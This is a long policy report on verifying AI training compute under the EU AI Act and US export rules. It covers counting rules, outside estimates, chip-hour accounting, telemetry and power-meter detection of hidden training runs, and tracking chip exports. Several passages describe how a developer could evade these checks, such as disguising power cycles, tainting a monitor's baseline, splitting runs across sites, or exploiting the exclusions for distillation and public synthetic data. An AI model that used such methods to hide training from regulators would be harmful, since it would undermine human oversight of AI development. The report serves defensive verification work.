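Two people can apply the formulas correctly to the same logs and get different totals if they count different stages. The European Commission's general rule, based on recital 111 of the AI Act, is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines list exceptions.

| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Where a dispute could arise |
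|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Whether the run started from an earlier model's weights |
| The developer's own fine-tuning | Counted | Which versions belong to the same model |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted where it updates parameters | Answers the model generates along the way |
| Private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | How much the developer discarded |
| Public synthetic data | Not counted | Who published it, and when |
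| Training a larger model for distillation | Not counted | Computation the larger model does for the smaller one |
| Training reward models | Not counted | Shared clusters and accounts |
| Failed experiments | Not counted if only people's knowledge carries over | Whether weights or data carried over as well |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | Not counted | Whether the results became training data |
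| Recomputation to save memory | Not counted | The size of the deduction |

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. California's SB 53 has its own, shorter list, described in the previous section.

The guidelines also define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it means only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which excludes generating synthetic data. For deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it means the cumulative total. A developer that wrongly thinks its model is below the threshold could carefully follow the narrower definition and enter 8 × 10²⁴ in its technical documentation, even though the cumulative total is 1.1 × 10²⁵. The AI Office should explicitly ask for the cumulative total.

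Generating text needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOP. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts under the guidelines. But the guidelines exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, on the grounds that such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. This exclusion has no stated condition on who published the data. A developer that spent 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP generating text could apparently post the text online before training on it and leave that compute out. The Commission would surely object, but it would have to rely on the general rule.

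Reinforcement learning combines generation and training. The model generates many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens, and the developer trains it on 1 trillion of them. The generation takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the training takes 2.4 × 10²⁴. The guidelines do not name the generation step, but the answers contribute to the model's capabilities and closely resemble private synthetic data, so the better reading is that both amounts count.

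Compute from a failed run doesn't count if the engineers start again from scratch, even if they learned from the failure, but if they restart from a saved checkpoint, the compute up to that checkpoint counts because the new model includes that training. The training log usually shows which happened. A new model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens starts with random predictions, so its initial loss (the measure of its prediction error) is about 11.8. A log that opens with a loss of 2 almost certainly belongs to a run that began with trained weights.

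Many gaps between the two formulas arise because developers save memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the chips do 8 instead of 6. In the worked example, they would perform 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the figure to declare would still be 3.6 × 10²⁵. Utilisation would be 53% if the developer counted the repeated work and 40% if it didn't.

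Excluding repeated calculations is reasonable, since they don't make the model more capable. One full repeat of the forward pass accounts for a quarter of the chips' total computation. Some methods repeat parts more than once, so the deduction could be larger, but the extra repeats should be visible in the training code.

It also makes sense to leave out evaluations and red-teaming, because counting them would give a developer just below the threshold a reason to do fewer safety tests.

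According to the European Commission, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the worked example, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires.

### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", which can come close to the teacher's performance with a fraction of the compute. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes how a company might exploit this. The company would train a teacher with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and never offer it in the EU. It would then use the teacher to train a student with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and sell the student there.

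The guidelines seem to allow this route, because they exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose the teacher is the model in the worked example and the student has 70 billion parameters. Training the student on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, and the teacher's 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't count.

But the exception covers only the teacher's training. The guidelines do not exclude the compute used to run the teacher for the student. If the developer runs the teacher over all 15 trillion tokens so that the student can imitate its predictions, the forward passes take 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold before adding the student's own training. If the teacher writes only 1 trillion tokens of training text, the forward passes take 8 × 10²³ FLOP and the student stays below the threshold. An inspector should therefore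 ask how many tokens the teacher processed for the student. The teacher's predictions plainly contribute to the student's capabilities, though a developer might reply that predictions about existing text aren't synthetic data.

Another part of the guidelines could defeat the strategy when the same company makes both models. The European Commission treats everything a developer does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where a model begins and ends. On that reading, the student may be a later stage of a model that has already crossed the threshold. The guidelines do not reconcile this with the exclusion of the teacher's compute. Harned points to a simpler backstop in the Act, under which a model can also qualify as high-impact based on benchmarks and other technical tools, whatever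 its compute.

### Whether thresholds should count every stage

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to pre-training compute, and the most they found was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model many times, so anyone counting fine-tuning would have to keep recalculating the total. Heim and Koessler think the exact measurement method isn't critical, because the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year. At that pace, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth.

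That argument is fair for setting a threshold, but it helps less when a regulator has to decide whether a particular company broke the law. The figures on fine-tuning are also out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training for reasoning. A rule that counted only pre-training would be easier to check but would now miss more of what makes models capable. The Act uses the broader count, which means more records to collect and more room for good-faith disagreement.

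Regulators will have more work as the number of models grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. If the threshold rose to 10²⁶, the developer in the worked example would have no reason to make its false utilisation claim, because it would be below the threshold even at 40% utilisation. The same disputes would then arise over larger models, whose developers have more money to contest them.

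The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, favours moving towards capability-based thresholds and treats compute as a useful stand-in until better measures are ready. For now, compute has the advantage that an inspector can recalculate it from records.

### Estimates from outside the company

Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere use the same two formulas to estimate training compute from public information. The error in their estimates depends mainly on what the developer has published.

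Meta's Llama 3 405B is an easy case because its name gives the number of parameters and Meta reported about 15.6 trillion training tokens. With these numbers, the first formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The match shows that the arithmetic is right but doesn't independently confirm Meta's declaration, because anyone who starts from Meta's token count will repeat any mistake in it.

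For a closed model the range is much wider. Suppose an analyst believes that a developer used 10,000 to 20,000 H100s for 50 to 90 days at 30–45% utilisation. The lowest values give 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the highest give 6.9 × 10²⁵, more than five times as much. The range is this wide because the estimate multiplies three inputs, each uncertain by a factor of two or less.

Such an estimate could still have been a good reason to request the token count from the developer that claimed 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the estimate's whole range. It could not help with the developer that declared 8 × 10²⁴ when its true total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, because the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty.

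Spending gives another rough check. In a 2024 calculation quoted by Harned, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the cost of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP at $7–10 million. At those prices, a company that spent $30 million could have bought 3 to 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But much of that money may have gone on the experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models that companies pay for before the final run, as Denain and Wu describe in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. If a third of the $30 million went on the final run, the estimate falls to between 1 and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the threshold. An outside estimate based on total spending will usually be too high, so a regulator shouldn't use it to accuse a company.

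### What to request when the figures disagree

A difference of 10% or 20% between the two calculations is normal. If the difference is larger, the regulator needs another record, usually one that can test the innocent explanation.

| Discrepancy | Possible innocent explanation | Next record to request |
|---|---|---|
| Chips performed up to a third more FLOP than the model formula gives | Recomputation to save memory | Training code and its memory settings |
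| Hardware figure is half the model figure | Utilisation and peak speed refer to different number formats | Number format used in training, and how the developer measured utilisation |
| Declared utilisation is far below 40% | Hardware failures, a new cluster, or text generation during reinforcement learning | Tokens per second for each stage, and fault reports from the time |
| Token count is much larger than the dataset | Repeated passes over the same data | Log of the program that feeds data to the model |
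| Checkpoint has a higher step number than the declared run | The developer changed the step size, or the counter continued from an earlier run | Step-size settings and the earlier run's logs |
| Loss is already low at the first step | The run began with another model's weights | Source of the starting weights and the compute used to train them |
| Final figure is far below the planned one | The developer stopped early or cut the budget | The decision to stop, and the last checkpoint |
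| EU and California figures differ | Different rules on synthetic data | Compute for each stage, listed separately |
| A small model performs far better than its compute suggests | Distillation, or better algorithms | Name of the teacher model and the tokens it processed |
| Outside estimate is several times the declared figure | Wrong guesses about chips or training time, or spending on other projects | Parameter count, token count and chip-hours |

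## Looking for training runs that were not declared

A regulator can recalculate every training run a developer has declared and still miss one that was not declared. Compute accounting addresses this problem by comparing declared chip use with the total computation the chips could have done.

1. List every cluster the company owned or rented during the year, with the number and type of chips and the dates it had them.
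2. Calculate each cluster's capacity in chip-hours.
3. Subtract the uses that the regulator has verified, including idle time and repairs.
4. Convert the remainder to FLOP and ask whether a run above the threshold would fit.

Regulators could also look for undeclared training runs by tracking electricity or training data, but in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues prefer to track chips. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no space, whereas AI chips have a fairly narrow purpose and thousands of them are hard to overlook.

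### A year's accounts for 50,000 chips

Suppose a developer has 50,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation they deliver about 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1.6% of that, and a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 16%. If the developer's books are accurate to within 10% of capacity, the regulator can rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 10²⁵.

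The accounts themselves are easier to keep in chip-hours, because utilisation varies from job to job. This fleet has 438 million chip-hours in a year. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 7 million of them and 10²⁶ takes 70 million. The developer's accounts might look like this:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | 180 | Training logs, with samples re-run |
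| Serving customers | 160 | Customer bills and tokens served |
| Experiments and fine-tuning | 50 | Scheduler logs and code |
| Idle time, faults and maintenance | 26 | Electricity readings and repair records |
| Unexplained | 22 | None |

The unexplained hours alone are enough for three runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the explained hours could also be wrong by 10% of capacity, another 44 million chip-hours are in doubt, for a total of 66 million. A hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would fit within that total at 50% utilisation, which requires 56 million chip-hours, but not at 40%, which requires 70 million. The regulator should therefore assume that a hidden run was at least as efficient as the best declared one.

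### How fleet size limits the method

The accounts can exclude a hidden run only if

Size of run > capacity × (unexplained share + possible error)

For a given threshold, this sets the largest fleet that a year's accounts can cover. The table assumes H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Unexplained share plus error | Largest fleet, threshold 10²⁵ | Largest fleet, threshold 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 chips | 80,000 chips |
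| 5% | 16,000 chips | 160,000 chips |
| 1% | 80,000 chips | 800,000 chips |

Compute accounting therefore works better for the higher thresholds in US state laws than for the EU's lower one, and it gets harder as a developer buys more chips.

Reconciling the accounts every month doesn't help much. The developer could train a 10²⁵ FLOP model in about 59 days on 5,000 chips, a tenth of its fleet, and no month's accounts would be off by more than 10%.

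Omitted compute is harder to detect when a model is declared just below a threshold. The developer that declared 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would reach the EU's threshold with another 2 × 10²⁴, which is 0.3% of what the 50,000 chips can do in a year. Accounts accurate to within 10% could rule out an omission that small only if the developer had about 1,600 chips or fewer. For a larger developer, the regulator would need evidence about that particular model, such as the second cloud company's invoices in the earlier example.

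### What has to be checked, and what exists

Accounts like these are only one part of the framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It also asks whether the declared uses really happened and whether the company has clusters that it left off the list. (It includes a check that declared work complies with the rules, but for a compute threshold that is just a comparison of two numbers.)

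| Check | What it needs | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of declared uses | Logs, checkpoints, code and data, and a computer that both sides trust to re-run samples | The records, and small-scale experiments with re-running |
| Completeness within declared clusters | A measure of total chip use that the operator can't alter, and an estimate of what the declared work required | Bills, meters and the chips' own counters, but no precise way to turn readings into FLOP |
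| Detection of undeclared clusters | Records that follow chips from factory to disposal, plus inspections and informants | Sales and customs records with gaps, some inspections, and whistleblower schemes |

A developer that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so a regulator gains little from perfecting one check while neglecting the others. A developer could also split an undeclared training run, hiding 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a declared cluster and 5 × 10²⁴ in an undeclared one. Each part is below the 10²⁵ threshold, but together they exceed it. The framework addresses this with a safety margin, such as looking for anything above half the threshold in each place.

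The framework is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. It is written for rival states, which might control their own chipmakers and order companies to lie. A regulator checking one company has an easier job because it can usually assume that Nvidia is not helping the company deceive it. The regulator can therefore place some trust in the chip's own performance counters, as long as the operator can't tamper with the software that reports them.

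To check that all training runs on declared clusters were declared, regulators need to know how much computing the chips did. No meter shows this directly, but the framework offers three ways to estimate it.

The simplest method is to count active chip-hours and assume that the developer ran its declared work efficiently. The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. Suppose the declared work comes to the full 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to occupy all 50,000 chips for the year at 40%. If the chips ran at 45%, they finished that work in 389 million chip-hours and had 49 million to spare, enough for another 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator that assumes 45% will catch an undeclared run that used those spare hours, but it will also suspect honest developers whose engineers only managed 40%. The paper suggests giving such companies technical help to reach the assumed speed.

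The regulator could instead measure the chips' power use and convert it into operations. This would count undeclared work too, but operations per watt vary with the type of work, the number format and the cooling. The regulator would also have to limit how many of the operations a developer may claim were repeated calculations.

The remaining option is to compare the pattern of the readings with the pattern the declared job should produce. Most of the recent research has focused on this approach.

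*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates how feasible several of these tools are and how long they would take to develop.

| Tool | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of what chips were used for | High | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Matching readings to a recorded baseline | High | Under 2 years |
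| Partial re-running | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring processor beside the chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

The survey dates from November 2024, so some of these periods have already passed. But they measure how much work is needed, and Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that little or no work was being done on most of the technical problems. The register is the obvious place to start because it requires only a new obligation to keep it.

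Limits on data links between groups of chips can let a regulator rule out large training runs without knowing what the chips computed. Large runs need thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, while a group of about 128 is enough to serve customers. If the links between groups are too slow for joint training, each group can only train alone, and 128 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform only 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. According to the survey, better methods of training across distant clusters could make such limits ineffective.

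### Telling training from other work

Chips report their power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings as they run. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether these readings can be used to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model, for instance to answer customers) and from other work such as physics simulations. They recorded nine kinds of reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, then trained a classifier on them. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Collecting the readings does not slow the chips down or reveal the model's weights or data.

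Accuracy fell when the researchers tried to fool the classifier, to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads. The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of runs that were not training. If the same rate applied to the 160 million chip-hours that the developer spent serving customers, it would wrongly flag almost 5 million of them, not far below the 7 million that a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take. A flag is therefore poor evidence by itself, but it is a reason to ask for the job's records.

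Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight chips and assumed that the operator could not falsify the readings. That assumption is reasonable when a cloud provider monitors its tenants, because they don't control the underlying machines, but much less so when a developer owns its data centre and sends the readings to a regulator.

A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that learns the pattern of current flowing into a chip during permitted work, then raises an alarm when the current departs from that pattern. It caught all 188 episodes of training that the experimenters had interleaved with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on all 50,000 chips would give about 5,700 false alarms an hour, so a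 regulator would have to look for alarms that persist across many chips at once.

The weak point is the recording of permitted work from which the monitor learns. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can classify training as normal and fail to flag it later. An inspector would have to be present for the recording and check the code that is running, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends.

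One meter on the whole building would be cheaper. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this pattern and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. The 15-minute readings a developer would normally hand over would average out these rises and falls.

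The operator can try to hide the cycle, but even the most effective disguise tested left at least 87% of runs detectable over a day. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise also needed roughly two to nearly four times as much compute to reach the same result.

All the study's power data came from a model of a data centre, in which the target run used 90% of the computing equipment's peak power and smaller background training jobs were treated as normal. The results therefore give little evidence about whether the method would detect a run on a tenth of the developer's chips while the rest serve customers. Meters on individual rows of racks might detect such a run, but they would cost more.

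None of these methods would have caught the synthetic training text that the developer in the running example left out of its declaration. Generating text is inference, so a classifier would correctly label those hours and nobody would look further. To check the EU's cumulative total, the regulator also has to find out where the text went. Hours spent serving customers should match the bills and tokens those customers received, and text that no customer received may have ended up in a training set.

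### Testing the list against other companies' records

The list of clusters in the first step comes from the company itself, so the regulator has to check it against records from the suppliers of the company's chips, computing time and power.

Cloud bills are the best of these sources. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the data that providers already collect for billing, improving their services and detecting fraud cover the main indicators a regulator needs. The regulator could ask every large provider how many chip-hours it sold to the developer and its subsidiaries, then compare the answers with the developer's declared list of providers. A provider that sold to the developer but is missing from the list is a very good lead. The comparison will miss purchases through a reseller or a friendly company unless the regulator knows to ask about those names too.

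Regulators can use chip sales records to check a company's declaration of the clusters it owns. If sellers' invoices show 56,000 H100s delivered and the company lists 50,000, the other 6,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 49 days. They might also be spare, broken, resold or still in boxes, and the company should be able to say which. Serial numbers would let an inspector check the answer.

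Power contracts are a rougher test. The chips in a cluster of 50,000 H100s have a combined rating of 35 megawatts, and the rest of the building needs power too. A contract for 150 megawatts at that site would suggest that the company has more equipment there or expects to. Companies often reserve power years ahead, so the regulator should compare the contract with metered use. Even high use doesn't prove training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that climate simulation and financial modelling also draw a lot of power.

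Financial records can reveal compute suppliers that regulators had not thought to question. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) compares finding undeclared training runs to catching people who split bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit, and proposes auditing organisations suspected of buying compute secretly. It estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $441 million under one proposed international agreement, a sum that should be hard to conceal.

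A company that can rent chips needs far less money for an undeclared run than one that has to buy them. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. A large developer could pay this from its cloud budget without forging any documents. The total would not look odd, so an auditor would have to match individual invoices to the cluster list.

### Protecting trade secrets

Developers will object that these checks expose their code, training data and model weights to officials, who might leak them or later work for a competitor. The objection is reasonable, but it applies much less to a cluster list or a cloud bill than to a request to re-run training.

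One option is to inspect the developer's material in a secure review room. The regulator supplies and guards the computers, so it can trust their results. The developer controls what enters and leaves the room, so it can limit the output to a short answer, such as whether a re-run matched the declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a supervised personal computer is enough for checking training code and records of how a company allocated its chips. Checks on model weights usually need a cluster. The arrangement slows follow-up questions, and an inspector who can't take copies away may struggle to prove a violation later.

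Confidential computing does something similar in hardware. The chip keeps data encrypted, runs only a program that both sides have approved, and signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute piloted confidential safety tests this way with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The hardware is not yet fully secure. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of the technology and related security features.

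*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a separate processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, that would sign a record of the chip's work. Many such processors could combine their records to prove that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure. Opening the case would erase the key that signs the records. This would suit a compute threshold well, but it is still a proposal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

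### Checking logs that the company wrote

A signature on a log shows who or what signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. It does not show that the log is true, and if the company's own software writes and signs the log, that software can sign a false one.

Signing is still useful if it happens early. The company could send the regulator a hash of each day's logs, a short string of characters calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash would not reveal the logs' contents, but a company that decided in November to remove a run from March could not do so unnoticed. To hide the run, it would have had to falsify the logs before sending the hashes.

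Re-running a sample of the logged training tests whether the log was true in the first place. Suppose the developer hides a run of 10²⁵ FLOP by including 7 million chip-hours of fictitious training in its declared total of 180 million. About 4% of the declared training is false. If the regulator picks segments at random and a false segment always fails the re-run, checking 75 segments gives it a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. For the model in the earlier worked example, re-running 75 segments of 100 steps each would take about 200,000 chip-hours, or 0.1% of the declared total.

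The regulator has to choose which segments to re-run after the developer has committed to its records, or the developer will prepare accurate records for only those segments. It should also time the re-run, because a developer might declare a genuine run but exaggerate the hours it took. It should check for duplicates too, since a developer could claim the same work twice. Even when the records are accurate, a re-run rarely matches them exactly, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Results so far suggest that these differences are small compared with those a false record produces, but few experiments have been done.

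### Rented and foreign clusters

Re-running can check only the runs that appear in the records. A developer could rent chips from several providers and give each a small part of the work, so that no single provider would see a run anywhere near the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers become less accurate when training is spread across providers.

A regulator can still work out a developer's total chip-hours by adding up the bills from all its providers. But Article 91 doesn't cover cloud companies, and a provider abroad may also be able to cite a local law against sharing its records. The regulator can instead ask the developer to collect the bills, name every supplier of computing at home and abroad, and authorise each one to confirm the chip-hours directly. If the developer refuses permission for one particular provider, the regulator at least knows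 to look more closely at the developer's use of that provider.

If the developer leaves a foreign provider off the list, the regulator must again rely on payments, chip sales and informants, or on outside evidence such as trade data and satellite images. Splitting the work across sites makes it harder for the developer to hide, because each extra site adds a contract and more people who know about it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that inspecting even one site can produce evidence that exposes the rest.

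## Obtaining records of where chips are and who uses them

An exported chip usually generates more paperwork than a training run, because it passes through several companies and at least one customs service before anyone uses it. BIS can get many of these papers from the American exporter. Records of who uses the chip afterwards are harder to obtain, because they belong to a data centre that is usually abroad. Two BIS rules from 2026 therefore make the exporter collect information from the data centre or vouch for it.

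### The papers for one server

The Malaysian data centre in the first section declared 2,000 chips. If they are Nvidia H100s, which manufacturers commonly sell in servers of eight, it should have 250 servers. The papers for one of them would look roughly like this:

| Document | Who writes it | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer | Product, quantity, price and delivery address | Whether the buyer is acting for someone else |
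| End-user statement | Buyer | The site and use the buyer has committed itself to | Whether the statement is true |
| Export licence | BIS, from the exporter's application | The parties, goods and use that BIS approved | Whether the parties kept to the terms |
| Export filing | Exporter or its freight agent | Quantity, value and recipient of a shipment from the US | Shipments between other countries |
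| Delivery receipt | Carrier and data centre | That boxes arrived on a certain day | What was in them, and where they went next |
| Serial-number list | Server maker, then data centre | Which chips belong in which server and rack | Whether they are still there |
| Cloud customer file | Data centre or its tenant | Who rents the chips, and who owns that customer | Whom the customer is working for |

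Two licence exceptions for chips not meant for data centres require a written purchase order, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024).

The Malaysian server may have no licence because it arrived in the spring, and shipments of this equipment to Malaysia first came under a general licence requirement in November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Before that, the exporter mainly had to check that the buyer did not belong to a company from China or another restricted country. BIS confirmed in May that this older requirement applies anywhere in the world, based on where the buyer is headquartered, according to Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026).

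The export filing goes into the Automated Export System, a US government database, so BIS can search for it without alerting the companies. The filing normally has no serial numbers. If a factory in Taiwan built the server and shipped it straight to Malaysia, there would be no US filing, even though the EAR would still apply to it.

Agreement between these documents can be weak evidence that they are accurate, because they may all rely on one statement by the buyer. If the buyer names a front company on the purchase order, the exporter will copy that name into the licence application and the export filing, and the carrier will deliver to that company. BIS would then have several documents naming the same false user.

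Comparing quantities is more productive. If the filings show 250 eight-chip servers and the delivery receipts show 225, BIS can ask about the other 25 servers (200 chips) before it sends anyone to count them. The serial-number list used for the count should cover the chips as well as the servers, because the number on a server's case doesn't show that all eight chips are inside.

### How long companies must keep the papers

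Part 762 of the EAR requires exporters to keep export records for five years and produce them when BIS asks. The five years run from the export or, if later, from any resale or diversion the exporter knows about. An exporter that shipped the server in April 2026 must keep its records until April 2031, or until 2033 if it knows that the data centre resold the server in 2028.

Once BIS has requested a record, the company can't destroy it without permission, even after the five-year retention period ends. Article 91 of the EU AI Act doesn't expressly require companies to keep records that have been requested.

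Part 762 also applies to companies abroad that take part in transactions covered by the EAR, such as a distributor that re-exports American servers. But it was doubtful whether Part 762 gave BIS any right to a foreign data centre's customer files. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes BIS's earlier advice that providing computing power was a service outside the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

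### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

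The limit works out at 758 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Within that limit, the Malaysian data centre could rent 757 of its 2,000 chips to Chinese companies. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to keep restricted companies from renting enough computing power to train or run advanced models, but the limit would slow down large training runs without necessarily stopping them.

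TPP measures speed, so a bill in chip-hours doesn't show whether a data centre has exceeded the limit. A bill for 504,000 chip-hours could mean 3,000 H100s running for a week, which is far above the limit, or about 58 running for a year, which is far below it. The exporter needs to know how many chips each customer could use at the same time.

It also needs to know whether to add together the use of different restricted companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to a restricted company, while WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive at the data centre. If three Chinese customers each rent 300 H100s, the data centre is within the limit on the first description and over it on the second, so a cautious exporter would count all 900.

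An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two of its own sites. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole, even if the link is only digital. But a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, for a total of 33 million TPP, without any operator exceeding the limit. BIS could argue that the customer's own software linked the three sites, but to notice the arrangement it would have to compare customer files that three exporters had collected.

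The rule also covers indirect access. If a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s and trains a model on them for a company in Shenzhen, those chips count, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The data centre's bills would name only the start-up, and the contract with the Shenzhen company would be in the start-up's files.

A second test applies to small data centres. BIS says a 2023 control already required a licence when a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its total compute. If a data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 700 to one Chinese company, those 700 chips total about 11 million TPP, which is within the new limit, but they are 70% of the data centre's compute. A customer file should therefore show the number of chips each customer rents and what share of the data centre's chips that is.

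BIS tells companies that violated the older control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deals "significant but contestable". Exporters that relied on BIS's earlier advice about computing services will contest them.

Whether an exporter needs a licence also depends on where the chips are going:

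| Destination | Is a licence needed? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | Yes | Usually refuses, but decides case by case for H200-class exports from the US to China and Macau |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for transactions involving only preapproved companies | Usually approves |
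| Countries in two other US control groups, D:1 and D:4 | Yes, with exceptions for some allies | Usually approves |
| Anywhere else | Only if the data centre's customers, the buyer's ownership or another control requires one | Case by case under the new data-centre control |

For American-owned recipients in the five countries, the exporter has to send BIS a monthly report instead of applying for a licence. According to The National Law Review, the report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. It need not include serial numbers. An inspector could use the report to check how many chips a site should have, but would need the server maker's list of serial numbers to check that the chips at the site were the ones exported.

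The 12 million TPP limit also applies to American-owned data centres, so the exemption doesn't let them rent unlimited computing power to Chinese companies.

The rule still applies after delivery. A data centre that later starts providing restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP must get a licence itself, even if it had no part in importing the chips. An exporter that ships without a licence has to warn the recipient of this requirement, and a copy of the warning would make it harder for the recipient to claim it didn't know. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep those customers.

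### What happens when a data centre does not answer

Under the EAR, an exporter has "knowledge" of a circumstance if it is aware that the circumstance is highly probable, so it can't protect itself by avoiding certainty. Exporters have also long been expected to resolve red flags before shipping. One red flag is a data centre that can't or won't give enough information about its customer checks. Under the November rule, BIS presumes in that case that the exporter knew of a restricted use unless it resolved the matter before going ahead.

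Suppose a data centre in Portugal orders 1,000 H100s. Exports to Portugal don't automatically require a licence. The American supplier asks who the data centre's customers are and who owns them, and the data centre replies that its contracts are confidential. Previously, the supplier could have argued that many honest companies keep their customers confidential. Now it has to find the answers elsewhere, apply for a licence or turn down the order. If it ships the servers anyway, BIS can presume that it knew unless the supplier shows how it resolved the red flag.

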